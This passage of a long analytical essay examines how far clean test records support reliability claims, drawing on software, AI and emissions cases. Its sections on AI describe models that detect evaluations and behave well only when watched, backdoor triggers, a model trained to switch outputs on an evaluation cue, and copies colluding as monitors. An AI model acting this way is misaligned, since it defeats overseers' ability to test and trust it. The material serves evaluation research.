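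Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reject the statistical approach more broadly. The formulas assume that a program has the same chance of success each time it runs, which Daniels and Tudor argue is usually false. In one of their examples, a program that mishandles 29 February starts running on 1 March 2016, completes 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and fails the next day. In another, a program with a counter that overflows works correctly 65,535 times and fails on the next run.

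Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples violate the conditions for using the formulas. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, since four years without a leap day are not a representative sample of a program's future, and runs that share a counter are not independent trials. But an assessor who saw only the 35,040 failure-free hours could not tell that either condition had failed. To find out, the assessor would have to examine the program, or at least think about which dates and stored values might matter.

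Aviation regulators largely avoid the problem. Their 10⁻⁹ target formally excludes software faults, and the industry's software standard, DO-178C, warns against inferring a failure rate from how strictly the software's developers worked. Developers instead show that they followed approved practices. Littlewood and Strigini object that this replaces a requirement nobody can verify with evidence too weak to show that the software meets it.

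Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, respond to some engineers they respect who would prefer better practices and no numbers at all. They argue that any argument about which practices are better is about how often the resulting systems will fail, so it can't avoid probability. Their case is persuasive, though it justifies stating uncertainty in numbers more than trusting any particular number.

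### Programs that fail together

If nobody can show that one program is reliable enough, several less reliable programs might be able to check each other. Running a second copy of the same software does little to protect against a design fault, because both copies contain it, as in the UK's 2023 flight-planning failure. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write different programs from the same specification. The programs run side by side, and the system uses the output that the majority agree on.

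Majority voting makes failures very rare if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three programs, each of which fails on one input in a million. The majority is wrong only when at least two fail on the same input, which happens with probability about 3 × (10⁻⁶)², or 3 in a trillion. At one input per second, the system would fail about once in 10⁸ hours. Without independence, its chance of failing in a given hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

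Knight and Leveson reported the best-known test of this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a carefully checked reference program.

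Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number expected if the programs failed independently at 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from different universities shared failures, so habits learned by classmates do not fully explain the overlap.

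Some of the mistakes were easy to make. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Other students overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. One program failed 231 times for this reason and another failed 37 times, and the first program failed on every input that the second failed on.

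Programs can fail together even if their authors never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. But the chance that both fail on a hard input is 1%, so they fail together on one input in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

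AI systems make the same experiment much cheaper to run. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. When these 48 programs were run on a million random inputs, at least two failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the failures occurred because programs calculated the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

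Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one program that failed 10,469 times. Voting is good at overruling a program like that, but it doesn't help when two of the three programs share a mistake, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar pattern across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was below 30%.

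Experiments like these can disprove independence, but they can't establish it at the reliability levels aviation needs. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably reveal no joint failures. Researchers might then assume independence and calculate that the system would fail about once in 3 billion hours, though the true failure rate would be more than 300 times higher.

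Another design pairs a complex main program with a backup so simple that it may contain no faults. The backup's only job is to bring the system to a safe state. Littlewood and Rushby showed that engineers can multiply the chance that the main program fails by the chance that the backup is imperfect. The textbook chapter on their approach takes each of these as 1 in 1,000, which gives 1 in a million. But engineers may have misunderstood what both programs need to do, so the chapter adds 1 in 100,000 for shared causes of this kind. Shared causes then account for more than 90% of the total, which is 1.1 in 100,000.

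### Conditions for the extrapolation

Bishop and colleagues calculate that 4,602 successful tests give 99% confidence that a safety system fails less than once in every 1,000 times it is needed. They state that this holds only if the testers recognise every failure and the test cases match the system's operational profile.

To meet the first condition, testers need some way of knowing the right answer. Knight and Leveson had a reference program to check against, but many systems have none. This condition has become more important as computers have become faster. Littlewood and Strigini observed in 2011 that simulation had made very long tests feasible, and that confidence now depended more on whether engineers could trust the test equipment and the method of recognising failures.

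Matching test inputs to real use is even harder. Knight and Leveson's million inputs were random, whereas a real radar would show almost the same picture from one scan to the next. They treated each input as an unusual event and estimated that, if such events came every ten minutes, the experiment represented about 20 years of service. That is a reasonable estimate of the amount of testing, but the measured failure rates would apply to a real system only if its unusual events resembled the random inputs. Daniels and Tudor cite the Ariane 5 rocket as an example of such a mismatch. Its software had worked on Ariane 4 but caused a disaster because the new rocket flew differently.

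The calculations also assume that neither the system nor its use will change. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, accepts that this assumption is normally false but still finds the calculations useful as a best case. A claim that needs more evidence than anyone has, even if nothing changes, is certainly too strong.

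## The assumption that failure does not depend on being observed

The calculations for taxis and for flight software share the same premises. An engineer who infers a future failure rate from a past record relies on five of them:

1. The failure rate is stable. No update or wear changes how often the system fails.
2. Trials are independent. One failure does not change the chance of another.
3. The operational profile is representative. The recorded uses contain the same situations as future uses, in about the same proportions.
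4. Recording is complete. Whenever the system failed, someone noticed and counted it as a failure.
5. Failure is independent of observation. In the same situation, the system is as likely to fail unobserved as observed.

The argument can often still be used when one of the first four assumptions is false, because engineers can estimate the resulting error and correct for it. After a software update, for example, they can start counting again, or carry over part of the old evidence as Zhao and colleagues do.

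Dependent trials make a record less informative than its size suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for tests of AI models, which often contain many rewordings of the same request. If the prompts come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, then n prompts carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If they came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be worth about 153 independent prompts, and the zero-failure bound would rise from about 0.6% to roughly 2%.

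Testers can also correct for an unrepresentative mix of situations. Suppose night driving makes up 40% of a car's use but only 10% of its tests. Each night-time result then gets a weight of 4, and each daytime result a weight of two-thirds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) builds this correction into a statistical guarantee for AI models. The correction works only if every situation that arises in deployment has some chance of appearing in the tests, because a situation that nobody tested has no results to weight.

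Incomplete recording is harder to correct, although a separate audit can sometimes estimate how many failures went unrecorded. Correction is harder still if the system's failure rate changes when it is observed, because someone would have to watch the system without it noticing.

### An exact statement

Call a use of the system observed if someone is checking it, and let s stand for the situation. For a taxi, the situation includes the road, the weather and the traffic. For a language model, it includes the request and the documents that come with it. The failure rate in tests is an average over situations:

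P(failure | observed) = Σ P(s | observed) × P(failure | s, observed)

The claim that engineers want to make is about a different average:

P(failure | unobserved) = Σ P(s | unobserved) × P(failure | s, unobserved)

A representative operational profile makes the first factor in each sum the same, since each situation is then equally common in both. Independence from observation makes the second factor the same:

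P(failure | s, observed) = P(failure | s, unobserved), for every situation s

The two averages must be equal if both premises hold. Otherwise, they match only if errors in opposite directions happen to cancel.

"Situation" here means the job and its surroundings, but not the signs that someone is checking. If it included those signs, a job with an inspector in the room and the same job without one would be two different situations. No situation could then occur both with and without a check, so the equation would be uninformative. The problem would move to the operational profile, because the tests would contain none of the situations that the claim is about.

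Statisticians would call this a missing-data problem, because the engineer wants to fill in the missing outcomes of unobserved uses from the outcomes on record. Donald Rubin's 1976 paper *Inference and Missing Data* sets out when an analyst may ignore the reasons for such gaps. His main condition is that the data are missing at random, meaning that, given the recorded data, the chance of a gap does not depend on the missing value. An income survey violates this condition if rich people refuse to answer more often than poorer people who are otherwise similar in the recorded data. Rubin also requires that whatever governs the gaps is separate from what the analyst wants to estimate. For confidence levels like those in the rule of three, the pattern of gaps must not depend on the recorded values either.

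For a safety record, missing at random means that a use ending in failure is as likely to be recorded as a use in the same situation that ends well. By Bayes' theorem, this is equivalent to the equation above.

Survey researchers usually meet Rubin's condition by choosing people at random and making sure they all answer. Random choice is not enough here, because checking a job can change its outcome. The machine that detects inspections works properly on whichever jobs the inspectors pick, so a random sample misses its failures like any other. Random selection solves the problem only if the system cannot detect the selection before it acts, as when an auditor draws a sample of finished work.

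### Why more checks do not help

Suppose a system has handled 1,000,000 uses, and inspectors checked 10,000 of them without finding a failure. If all five premises hold, the zero-failure bound is 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%. But if failure may depend on being observed, the checks put no limit on failures in the other 990,000 uses. The system may have handled all of those correctly or failed in every one, so its overall failure rate could be anything from 0 to 99%.

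| Clean checks among 1,000,000 uses | Zero-failure bound, if all five premises hold | Possible overall rate without independence from observation |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0 to 99% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0 to 90% |
| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 0 to 50% |

Checking ten times as many uses makes the zero-failure bound ten times lower, but it narrows the range of possible failure rates by just nine percentage points, and only because fewer uses are left unobserved. For future uses that nobody checks, the range is 0 to 100% in every row.

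An ordinary shortage of data is different, because a tester with a large enough budget can overcome it. Kaur calculates that a tester needs 458 clean prompts to shift the odds tenfold in favour of a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. If both rates are a hundred times lower, the tester needs about 46,000, but each one still adds evidence.

An analyst who doubts that failure is independent of observation can instead make a weaker assumption, such as that the unobserved failure rate is at most one percentage point above the observed rate. After 10,000 clean checks among 1,000,000 uses, the overall rate is then at most about 1.02%. Nearly all of that figure comes from the assumption, so further clean checks would barely lower it. The analyst therefore needs some basis other than the checks for choosing one percentage point.

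### Three explanations for a clean record

Evaluators rarely think that every failure rate from 0 to 99% is equally plausible. Suppose an evaluator instead starts with a 60% probability that the system is sound, meaning that it never fails. The evaluator also thinks there is a 35% probability that it is faulty, with a failure rate of 1% whether or not anyone is watching, and a 5% probability that it is deceptive and always behaves well in tests.

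The system then passes 1,000 tests. A sound system was certain to do so, and so was a deceptive one. A faulty system had a chance of 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. To update the probabilities, the evaluator multiplies each prior by the chance of the result and rescales so that they add up to 100%. The probability of deception becomes

0.05 / (0.60 + 0.35 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ + 0.05) ≈ 7.7%

| Clean tests | Sound | Faulty | Deceptive |
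|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 100 | 77.1% | 16.5% | 6.4% |
| 300 | 89.9% | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 92.3% | 0.002% | 7.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 92.3% | practically 0 | 7.7% |

The tests have almost ruled out the faulty explanation, but they have not made deception more plausible relative to soundness. The odds between those two are 12 to 1 in every row. Deception has become more probable only because it and soundness share the probability lost by the faulty explanation, in proportion to their priors.

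This greatly affects the expected harm. Suppose that a deceptive system would fail in one in ten unobserved uses. Before the tests, the evaluator should expect a failure rate of 0.85% in unobserved use, made up of 0.35% from the faulty explanation and 0.5% from the deceptive one. After 1,000 clean tests, the expected rate is still 0.77%, more than twice the zero-failure bound of 0.3%. If the evaluator had ignored deception and divided its 5% between the other explanations in proportion, the expected rate would have fallen from 0.37% to about 1 in 4 million. The 5% prior on deception accounts for the whole difference between these results.

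The example assumes the worst case, in which the deceptive system recognises every test. If it slipped up in one test in 1,000, it would have only a 37% chance of passing all 1,000, and the probability that the system is deceptive would fall from 5% to 3%. After 10,000 clean tests, that probability would be well below a thousandth of one per cent. Long testing is therefore good evidence against a deceptive system that sometimes slips up, as perhaps most would, but it cannot distinguish a sound system from one that recognises every test.

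Kaur suggests that testers measure how often their procedure catches a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. This is sensible because a procedure that rarely catches such a model provides little evidence when it finds nothing. But if the model under test recognises the procedure and the reference model did not, the measurement makes the test look more powerful than it is. To change the 12 to 1 odds, the evaluator needs evidence that sound and deceptive systems would probably produce at different rates, such as evidence about how developers trained the system or how it works inside.

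### What the 2026 proofs establish

Several papers from 2026 prove versions of this result, all using an idea that *Learning to Test* (2026) sets out for detecting instability in dynamical systems. A system that is stable in every tested context can be altered by adding a disturbance that acts only in untested contexts and pushes the system past its safe limits. The original and altered systems produce the same data in the tested contexts, so no analysis of that data can tell them apart. A statistical test that wrongly flags the stable system at most 5% of the time will also flag the unstable one at most 5% of the time. More data from the tested contexts does not help, so the analyst has to assume some link between those contexts and the untested ones.

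Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, applies the idea to language models. The theorem assumes that testers see only a finite set of interactions, that models can respond to signs of evaluation, and that two models exist that behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently elsewhere. Then no test of behaviour can identify which of the two models the testers have. This conclusion nearly restates the third assumption, and the proof is short. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limit and not a universal impossibility, which seems right. The more useful part of the paper shows how easily such pairs of models arise.

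In one demonstration, simulated agents cross a grid with deadly lava tiles. Every evaluation layout has visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava. Another treats the guardrails as a sign of evaluation and takes a risky shortcut when they are missing. Across 100,000 evaluation runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

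The other demonstration uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it to output "refuse" when its instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced deployment. It chose the right label for every new request when the announcement used the same words as in training. Across 2,880 cases with different wording, it chose the right label in only 15.9% and produced no valid label in two-thirds. Standard training can therefore produce a model that changes its output in response to a signal that it is being evaluated. But because this model was deliberately trained to do so, and failed when the wording changed, the experiment doesn't show how often models develop this behavior on their own.

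Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, goes further and calculates how wrong an estimate must be. The theorem compares a safe model with one that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs. A share ε of test inputs are triggers, and so are at least a share δ of deployment inputs. L is the extra harm on a trigger input, on a scale from 0 to 1. If testers draw m inputs at random from the test mix, then any method of estimating the risk in deployment has an average error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

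(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)^m

For a deceptive system, ε is the chance that a test gives it no sign that it is being tested. Suppose ε is one in 100,000, half of deployment inputs are triggers, and each triggered failure does the maximum harm. After 10,000 tests, the error is still at least 11 percentage points. By the rule of three, it would take about 300,000 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the model at least once. If ε is zero, the error is at least 12.5 points however many tests there are. More tests can therefore lower this bound when ε is small but positive, but not when it is zero. Making a few tests indistinguishable from deployment can be more useful than adding many that the system can recognise.

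In Srivastava's second theorem, testers can choose each input based on earlier answers. The triggers are scattered across all possible inputs so that no search method beats random guessing. The guaranteed error is (εL/4) × (1 − mε), which is tiny when ε is tiny. In this construction the triggers are, on average, as rare in deployment as in tests, so the theorem mostly shows that a small risk is hard to measure. It does not show that clever testers could miss a large risk.

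Srivastava's third theorem uses cryptography. Every deployment input carries a kind of password that the model can recognise but testers cannot forge. The model misbehaves on every deployment input, yet no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish it from a safe model. This result relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires that testers have no access to deployment inputs, because a tester could replay a recorded input along with its password. All three theorems concern worst cases that Srivastava constructed, and Srivastava states explicitly that they do not imply that typical models behave like this.

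A different kind of result limits how far behaviour in tests and deployment can diverge. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, proves that the gap between the two risks is at most

B × √(2I)

where B is the greatest possible harm from one action, and I is the amount of information that the model's inputs carry about whether it is in a test. The bound applies if the same action does equal harm in both settings. If the inputs carry no information at all, the gap is zero, because a system cannot respond to a difference that it has no way of detecting.

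A related bound is easier to picture. Suppose that half of all inputs come from tests, and that the best possible guesser, seeing only what the model sees, can tell whether an input comes from a test with accuracy a. The gap in failure rates can then be at most 2a − 1. If the guesser is right 60% of the time, the gap can be as large as 20 percentage points. To guarantee a gap of at most one point, accuracy must not exceed 50.5%. Showing this could supply the missing reason for an assumption like "at most one percentage point", but it would be very difficult because nobody can be sure of having found the best possible guesser. Santos-Grueiro also says that the information in long interactions is generally intractable to measure.

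Current language models fall far short of this standard in conventional tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that signs of evaluation awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a model may be aware of being tested without mentioning it, so testers cannot take its silence as reassurance.

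Li and colleagues prove that their method puts an upper limit on the chance that the next use will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen before, but the proof relies on premises that deception could violate. Developers can check the limit after every test and stop once it is low enough, without invalidating it. In an experiment based on real sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories, the method needed about 3,045 sessions on average to show that this chance was below 10%.

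The guarantee requires a reliable way to identify failures and independent test inputs, drawn either from the deployment mix or from one that differs from it in a known way. If the inputs contain signs of testing that are absent from ordinary use, they do not come from the deployment mix. Weighting the tests cannot correct this when every test contains such signs, because none is an example of unobserved use. Li and colleagues' proof is useful for systems that cannot recognise their tests, but developers would have to establish separately that their model is such a system.

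### Whether this is only distribution shift

Distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in testing and those in deployment, can cause very large drops in performance without any deception. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial in which people used chatbots for medical advice. Given complete case descriptions written by doctors, the chatbots identified the relevant conditions 95% of the time. When people used them to work out what was wrong, the figure was 34%.

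Raman and colleagues found that replacing the doctors' descriptions with questions written by patients reduced accuracy to 83%, and moving from single questions to conversations reduced it to 64%. They attribute the other 30 points of the loss to how people used the answers, which a benchmark can measure only by studying real users. They warn that the exact split may differ in other settings.

Formally, a deceptive system is another case of shifted inputs. If we count signs that the system is being checked as part of the input, then the inputs have shifted and the system has responded. Srivastava illustrates trigger inputs with a car that developers rarely tested in snow, an example that involves no deception. Santos-Grueiro's theorem likewise covers both a model that relies on familiar cues and one that switches strategy, because the two look the same during evaluation.

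Testers can discover an ordinary failure by recreating the conditions that cause it. A car that cannot handle snow will fail in front of its inspectors if they test it in snow, just as the security camera will fail in the dark. Researchers could find each part of the medical gap by changing the questions or the users, whether or not the chatbots could detect that they were in a study. With a deceptive system, testers can add snow, darkness, real patients and long conversations, but they will record no failures unless they also remove the evidence that they are watching.

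That may not always be possible. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet used for. Testers have no ordinary deployment of these tasks to imitate, and a model could reasonably suspect an evaluation from the task alone, however realistic the setting.

### Deliberate harm by people

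Some kinds of deliberate harm have usable rates, even though people also choose when to do harm and may hide their intentions from anyone who assesses them. In the LessWrong post *Humans are very reliable agents*, alyssavance (2022) argued that people cause fatal accidents extremely rarely. A commenter objected that pilots sometimes crash planes on purpose. alyssavance replied that Wikipedia listed eight such cases on commercial flights in fifty years, out of roughly a billion flights, and that some of the eight were ambiguous. If all eight are genuine, the rate is about 8 per billion flights, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 16 per billion.

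This is rough, but good enough to show that the risk per flight is very low. If we can do this for pilots, who are capable of deception, why not for AI systems?

Part of the answer is that the figure comes from real flights, not from watching pilots in simulators. A pilot who plans to crash may well pass every medical examination and test flight, for the same reasons that a deceptive system passes its tests. But people notice when an airliner crashes, even if they dispute the cause. An AI system whose harmful acts were as conspicuous as plane crashes would also build up a meaningful record in deployment, but a harm such as a hidden security hole in software is much easier to miss.

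The rate also averages over many people with separate lives and motives. One pilot's decision to crash has little to do with another's, though imitation may link a few cases. Thousands of uneventful careers are therefore evidence about the next pilot, who comes from the same population and was selected in a similar way. The population changes slowly, so next year's rate will probably resemble last year's.

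Copies of one AI model are not a population in this sense, because they have the same parameters and the same training. If one copy would misbehave in a certain situation, the others probably would too. Among 100,000 pilots, each with an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous pilots is one. There will usually be none, one or two, and the chance of more than five is below 1 in 1,000. If a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, the expected number of dangerous copies among 100,000 is also one, but either all of them will be dangerous or none will.

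Kaur's formula for related prompts can show what this does to the evidence. If we treat the copies as one family and ask whether each is deceptive, the answers have a correlation of 1, and the formula gives

100,000 / (1 + 99,999 × 1) = 1

For this question, watching 100,000 copies is the same as watching one model 100,000 times. Even a correlation of 0.01 between the copies would mean they provide only about as much information as 100 independent agents. Kaur similarly argues that if a model adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested, all the test results depend on that one choice, which limits how much we can learn from them together.

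Copies with the same disposition would not necessarily all act at once. They receive different inputs, and language models usually choose their words partly at random, so failures could be scattered over time. Failures could also cluster if the copies respond to something they all encounter, such as a date or a news report. Nobody has a well-established value for the correlation in practice. Li and colleagues leave agents that depend on one another's outputs to future work, and say the challenge would be to determine the form of that dependence. The multi-version experiments suggest caution, since even programs with different authors failed together far more often than independence would predict.

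Shared dispositions also weaken the safeguard of having one system monitor another. A second pilot is a check on the first because the two are very unlikely to both want to crash the plane. But when one copy of a model monitors another, the disposition that leads one to attempt a harmful act may also lead the other to allow it.

A developer could instead treat each model as one member of a population of models, as airlines do with pilots. The model would be the right unit, but the sample would be small, and its members would differ in size, training and ability. If 20 earlier models had all been sound, and the next one came from the same population, the 95% upper confidence limit on its chance of being deceptive would be about 14%. The developer would also need to know that those 20 models were sound, and could not learn this from their clean test records.

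## Machines and firms that behaved better when tested

Researchers have occasionally observed a system without affecting its behaviour, sometimes while looking for something else. In each case below, the people or machines inspected did better during official checks than at other times.

### Volkswagen's two modes

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage health. Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that it meets a NOx limit. The carmaker submits results from a dynamometer, which has rollers that let the wheels turn while the car stays still. The driver follows a published pattern of speeds, which makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise.

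Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat*. According to the company's plea agreement, supervisors realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that met the stricter American NOx limit and also attracted enough buyers. Engineers working for them wrote software that recognised the published speed patterns used in emissions tests. When the software detected a test, the car ran in a mode that met the limit. Otherwise, the car ran with much less effective emissions controls, and its NOx emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit.

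Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, did something similar with its larger 3.0-litre engines. Outside tests, the software injected less of the urea solution that removes NOx from the exhaust. The cars could therefore have smaller urea tanks, more trunk space and longer intervals between services.

The scheme lasted from May 2006 to November 2015. About 590,000 American cars from model years 2009 to 2016 had the software, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA found that the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times.

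In 2012, parts began to fail in some Volkswagen customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the software was mistakenly keeping the cars in test mode on the road, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they recognised a test. They also made it check the angle of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen put the new version into new cars and later into existing ones during maintenance, and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement. The update made the cars better at recognising tests, but certification results could not have revealed this because the cars passed both before and after it.

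### How road measurements exposed the cars

The first strong evidence came from a team at West Virginia University, which the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, had hired to study diesel emissions in ordinary American driving. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports that the team drove three cars over five California routes, covering highways, cities and hills, and measured the exhaust with portable equipment. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens with the same engine, also went through the standard test at a laboratory run by the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator. The NOx limit was about 0.04 grams per kilometre.

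| Car | Method of removing NOx | Laboratory result (g/km) | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Trap in the exhaust | 0.022 | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | Urea solution | 0.016 | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| C (another make) | Urea solution | – | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the hilly route |

Emissions are usually highest just after a cold start, but the road tests began with warm engines, so cold starts could not explain the difference. Hills probably explain some of it, since even Car C exceeded the limit on the hilly route. But Car A averaged at least 15 times the limit on every route, including the highway.

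The choice of roads still mattered. Car B also made a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, averaging about six times the emissions limit. It met the limit on flat stretches of highway with cruise control set at about 120 kilometres per hour, so a road test confined to that kind of driving would have missed the problem.

A statistician with only the laboratory data would have found nothing wrong. Car B's three laboratory runs had a standard deviation of 0.002 grams per kilometre, so the limit was about 12 standard deviations above their average. Assuming normally distributed results, and allowing for the small number of runs, the chance that the next run would exceed the limit was below 1%. That was a good prediction for the laboratory, and twenty more runs there would have made it more precise, but they would have provided no information about emissions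 on the road. US regulators also required tests of cars that had already driven at least 50,000 miles, but those tests took place on dynamometers too.

The researchers proposed a budget of about $194,000 for the road study and received about $69,000, according to slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019). The slides acknowledge that "serendipity played a major role". The study was meant to compare ways of controlling NOx, and it found a discrepancy but did not explain it.

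Volkswagen exploited that uncertainty. Its employees learned of the results in March 2014, and for more than a year they gave CARB false explanations, such as blaming driving patterns and technical faults. CARB ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, and regulators eventually threatened not to certify the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015, an employee defied his supervisors' instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on the dynamometer and on the road. The company formally admitted the cheating on 3 September.

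In principle, testers could have looked for the cause by driving the published speed pattern on a track, or by turning the steering wheel during a dynamometer run. But to choose these checks deliberately, they would have had to guess which signs the software used to recognize a test.

CARB's *Measuring Real-World Emissions from the On-Road Passenger Fleet* reports that remote sensing of traffic also found excessive NOx from Volkswagen and Audi diesels built from 2009 onwards. Remote sensors measure exhaust as a car drives past. They provide less detail than equipment fitted to the car, but the car's software has very little to detect.

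### What regulators changed

A week after its public accusation on 18 September 2015, the EPA announced that it would routinely screen for defeat devices, the legal term for software or hardware that weakens a car's emissions controls outside the test. Around the same time, CARB told carmakers that it would use enhanced procedures to test modern diesel cars.

European officials were already working on the problem. Earlier research for the European Commission had found that diesel cars emitted, on average, four to seven times the permitted NOx on certain road routes. Thompson and colleagues describe two remedies that a Commission working group was considering by 2014: generating a random speed pattern for each laboratory test and measuring emissions on the road. ICCT (2014) analysed 97 road trips by 15 diesel cars, mostly with data from members of a working group that was preparing on-road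 tests for approving new cars.

Since September 2017, the European Union has required new models to pass a road test with portable equipment, in addition to the laboratory test, before they can go on sale. At first, the rules allowed NOx emissions on the road to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit. Both Volkswagens in the West Virginia study would have exceeded even this limit by a wide margin on most of their routes.

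Road testing can reveal cheating that thousands more laboratory runs would miss, because software cannot recognise a road test by matching one published speed pattern. The software might still find other signs of a test, such as an effect of the measuring equipment on the exhaust, so road testing makes this sort of cheating harder but does not rule it out.

### Air pollution on the days between samples

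Volkswagen's software reacted to a test in progress. If the dates of the checks are public, people can respond to the calendar instead.

US counties must keep airborne particles below national limits. Many official monitors collect particles on filters, which staff have to fetch and analyse. A site costs about $41,000 a year if it samples daily and $21,000 if it samples every sixth day, so the EPA lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. The six-day cycle is quite a good sampling plan because it covers every day of the week and all the seasons, but the EPA publishes the dates before each year begins, so anyone can look up which days will count.

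In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used a NASA satellite to measure particle pollution on the five days between monitored days. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and estimates how many particles are in the air from how much sunlight they scatter and absorb. It covers each 10-by-10-kilometre square whether or not the monitor on the ground is running. Zou compared monitored and unmonitored days at 1,193 sites from 2001 to 2013. Particle levels were 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The five unmonitored days did not differ significantly from one another.

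Satellite readings are an imperfect substitute for ground measurements because they cover the whole column of air at one time of day, but an error in them could produce this gap only if it followed the same six-day cycle. Zou also looked for the gap where nobody had a reason to create it, and found none around monitors that sampled every day or around more than 800 monitors that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites where a six-day monitor closed, the gap was about 2.1% while the monitor operated and disappeared afterwards because pollution rose on the former sampling days. This suggests that people had been reducing pollution on those days, not just moving it to others.

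Firms seem to have cut pollution on monitored days mainly when recent levels had been high. After a month in which a county's fine particles exceeded the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, pollution differed by more than 7% between monitored and unmonitored days. When pollution had been far below the limit, there was no detectable gap. Local governments probably played a part. Zou examined pollution warnings, which ask people to drive less and save energy, in 346 cities and other areas. Officials were about 10% more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day, but this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so it cannot explain the whole gap. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product manufacturers, which often have spare capacity and can presumably shift production by a day.

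Someone with only the official readings would have treated about 61 days a year as a fair sample of all 365. If ground-level particles followed the satellite readings, the average would be about 1.3% too low. A county with a recorded average of 14.9 would have had a true average of 15.1, just over the limit. Ten more years of readings on the same schedule would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

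Sampling more often helped. At sites that sampled one day in three, the gap was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at some of these sites that were far from any daily monitor. Extra sampling days help partly by changing behaviour, since it is harder to hold pollution down every third day than every sixth. Zou also considers random dates, but staff need notice to collect the filters, and local officials who know the dates might not keep them secret.

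In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou studied monitors that stopped recording at convenient times. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days when officials had issued a pollution alert. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. The official data were more useful here than at the six-day sites, where the gaps followed a fixed schedule. Because both the alerts and the missing samples were on record, an analyst could see that samples were missing more often on days when officials expected bad air.

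### Hospitals during inspection weeks

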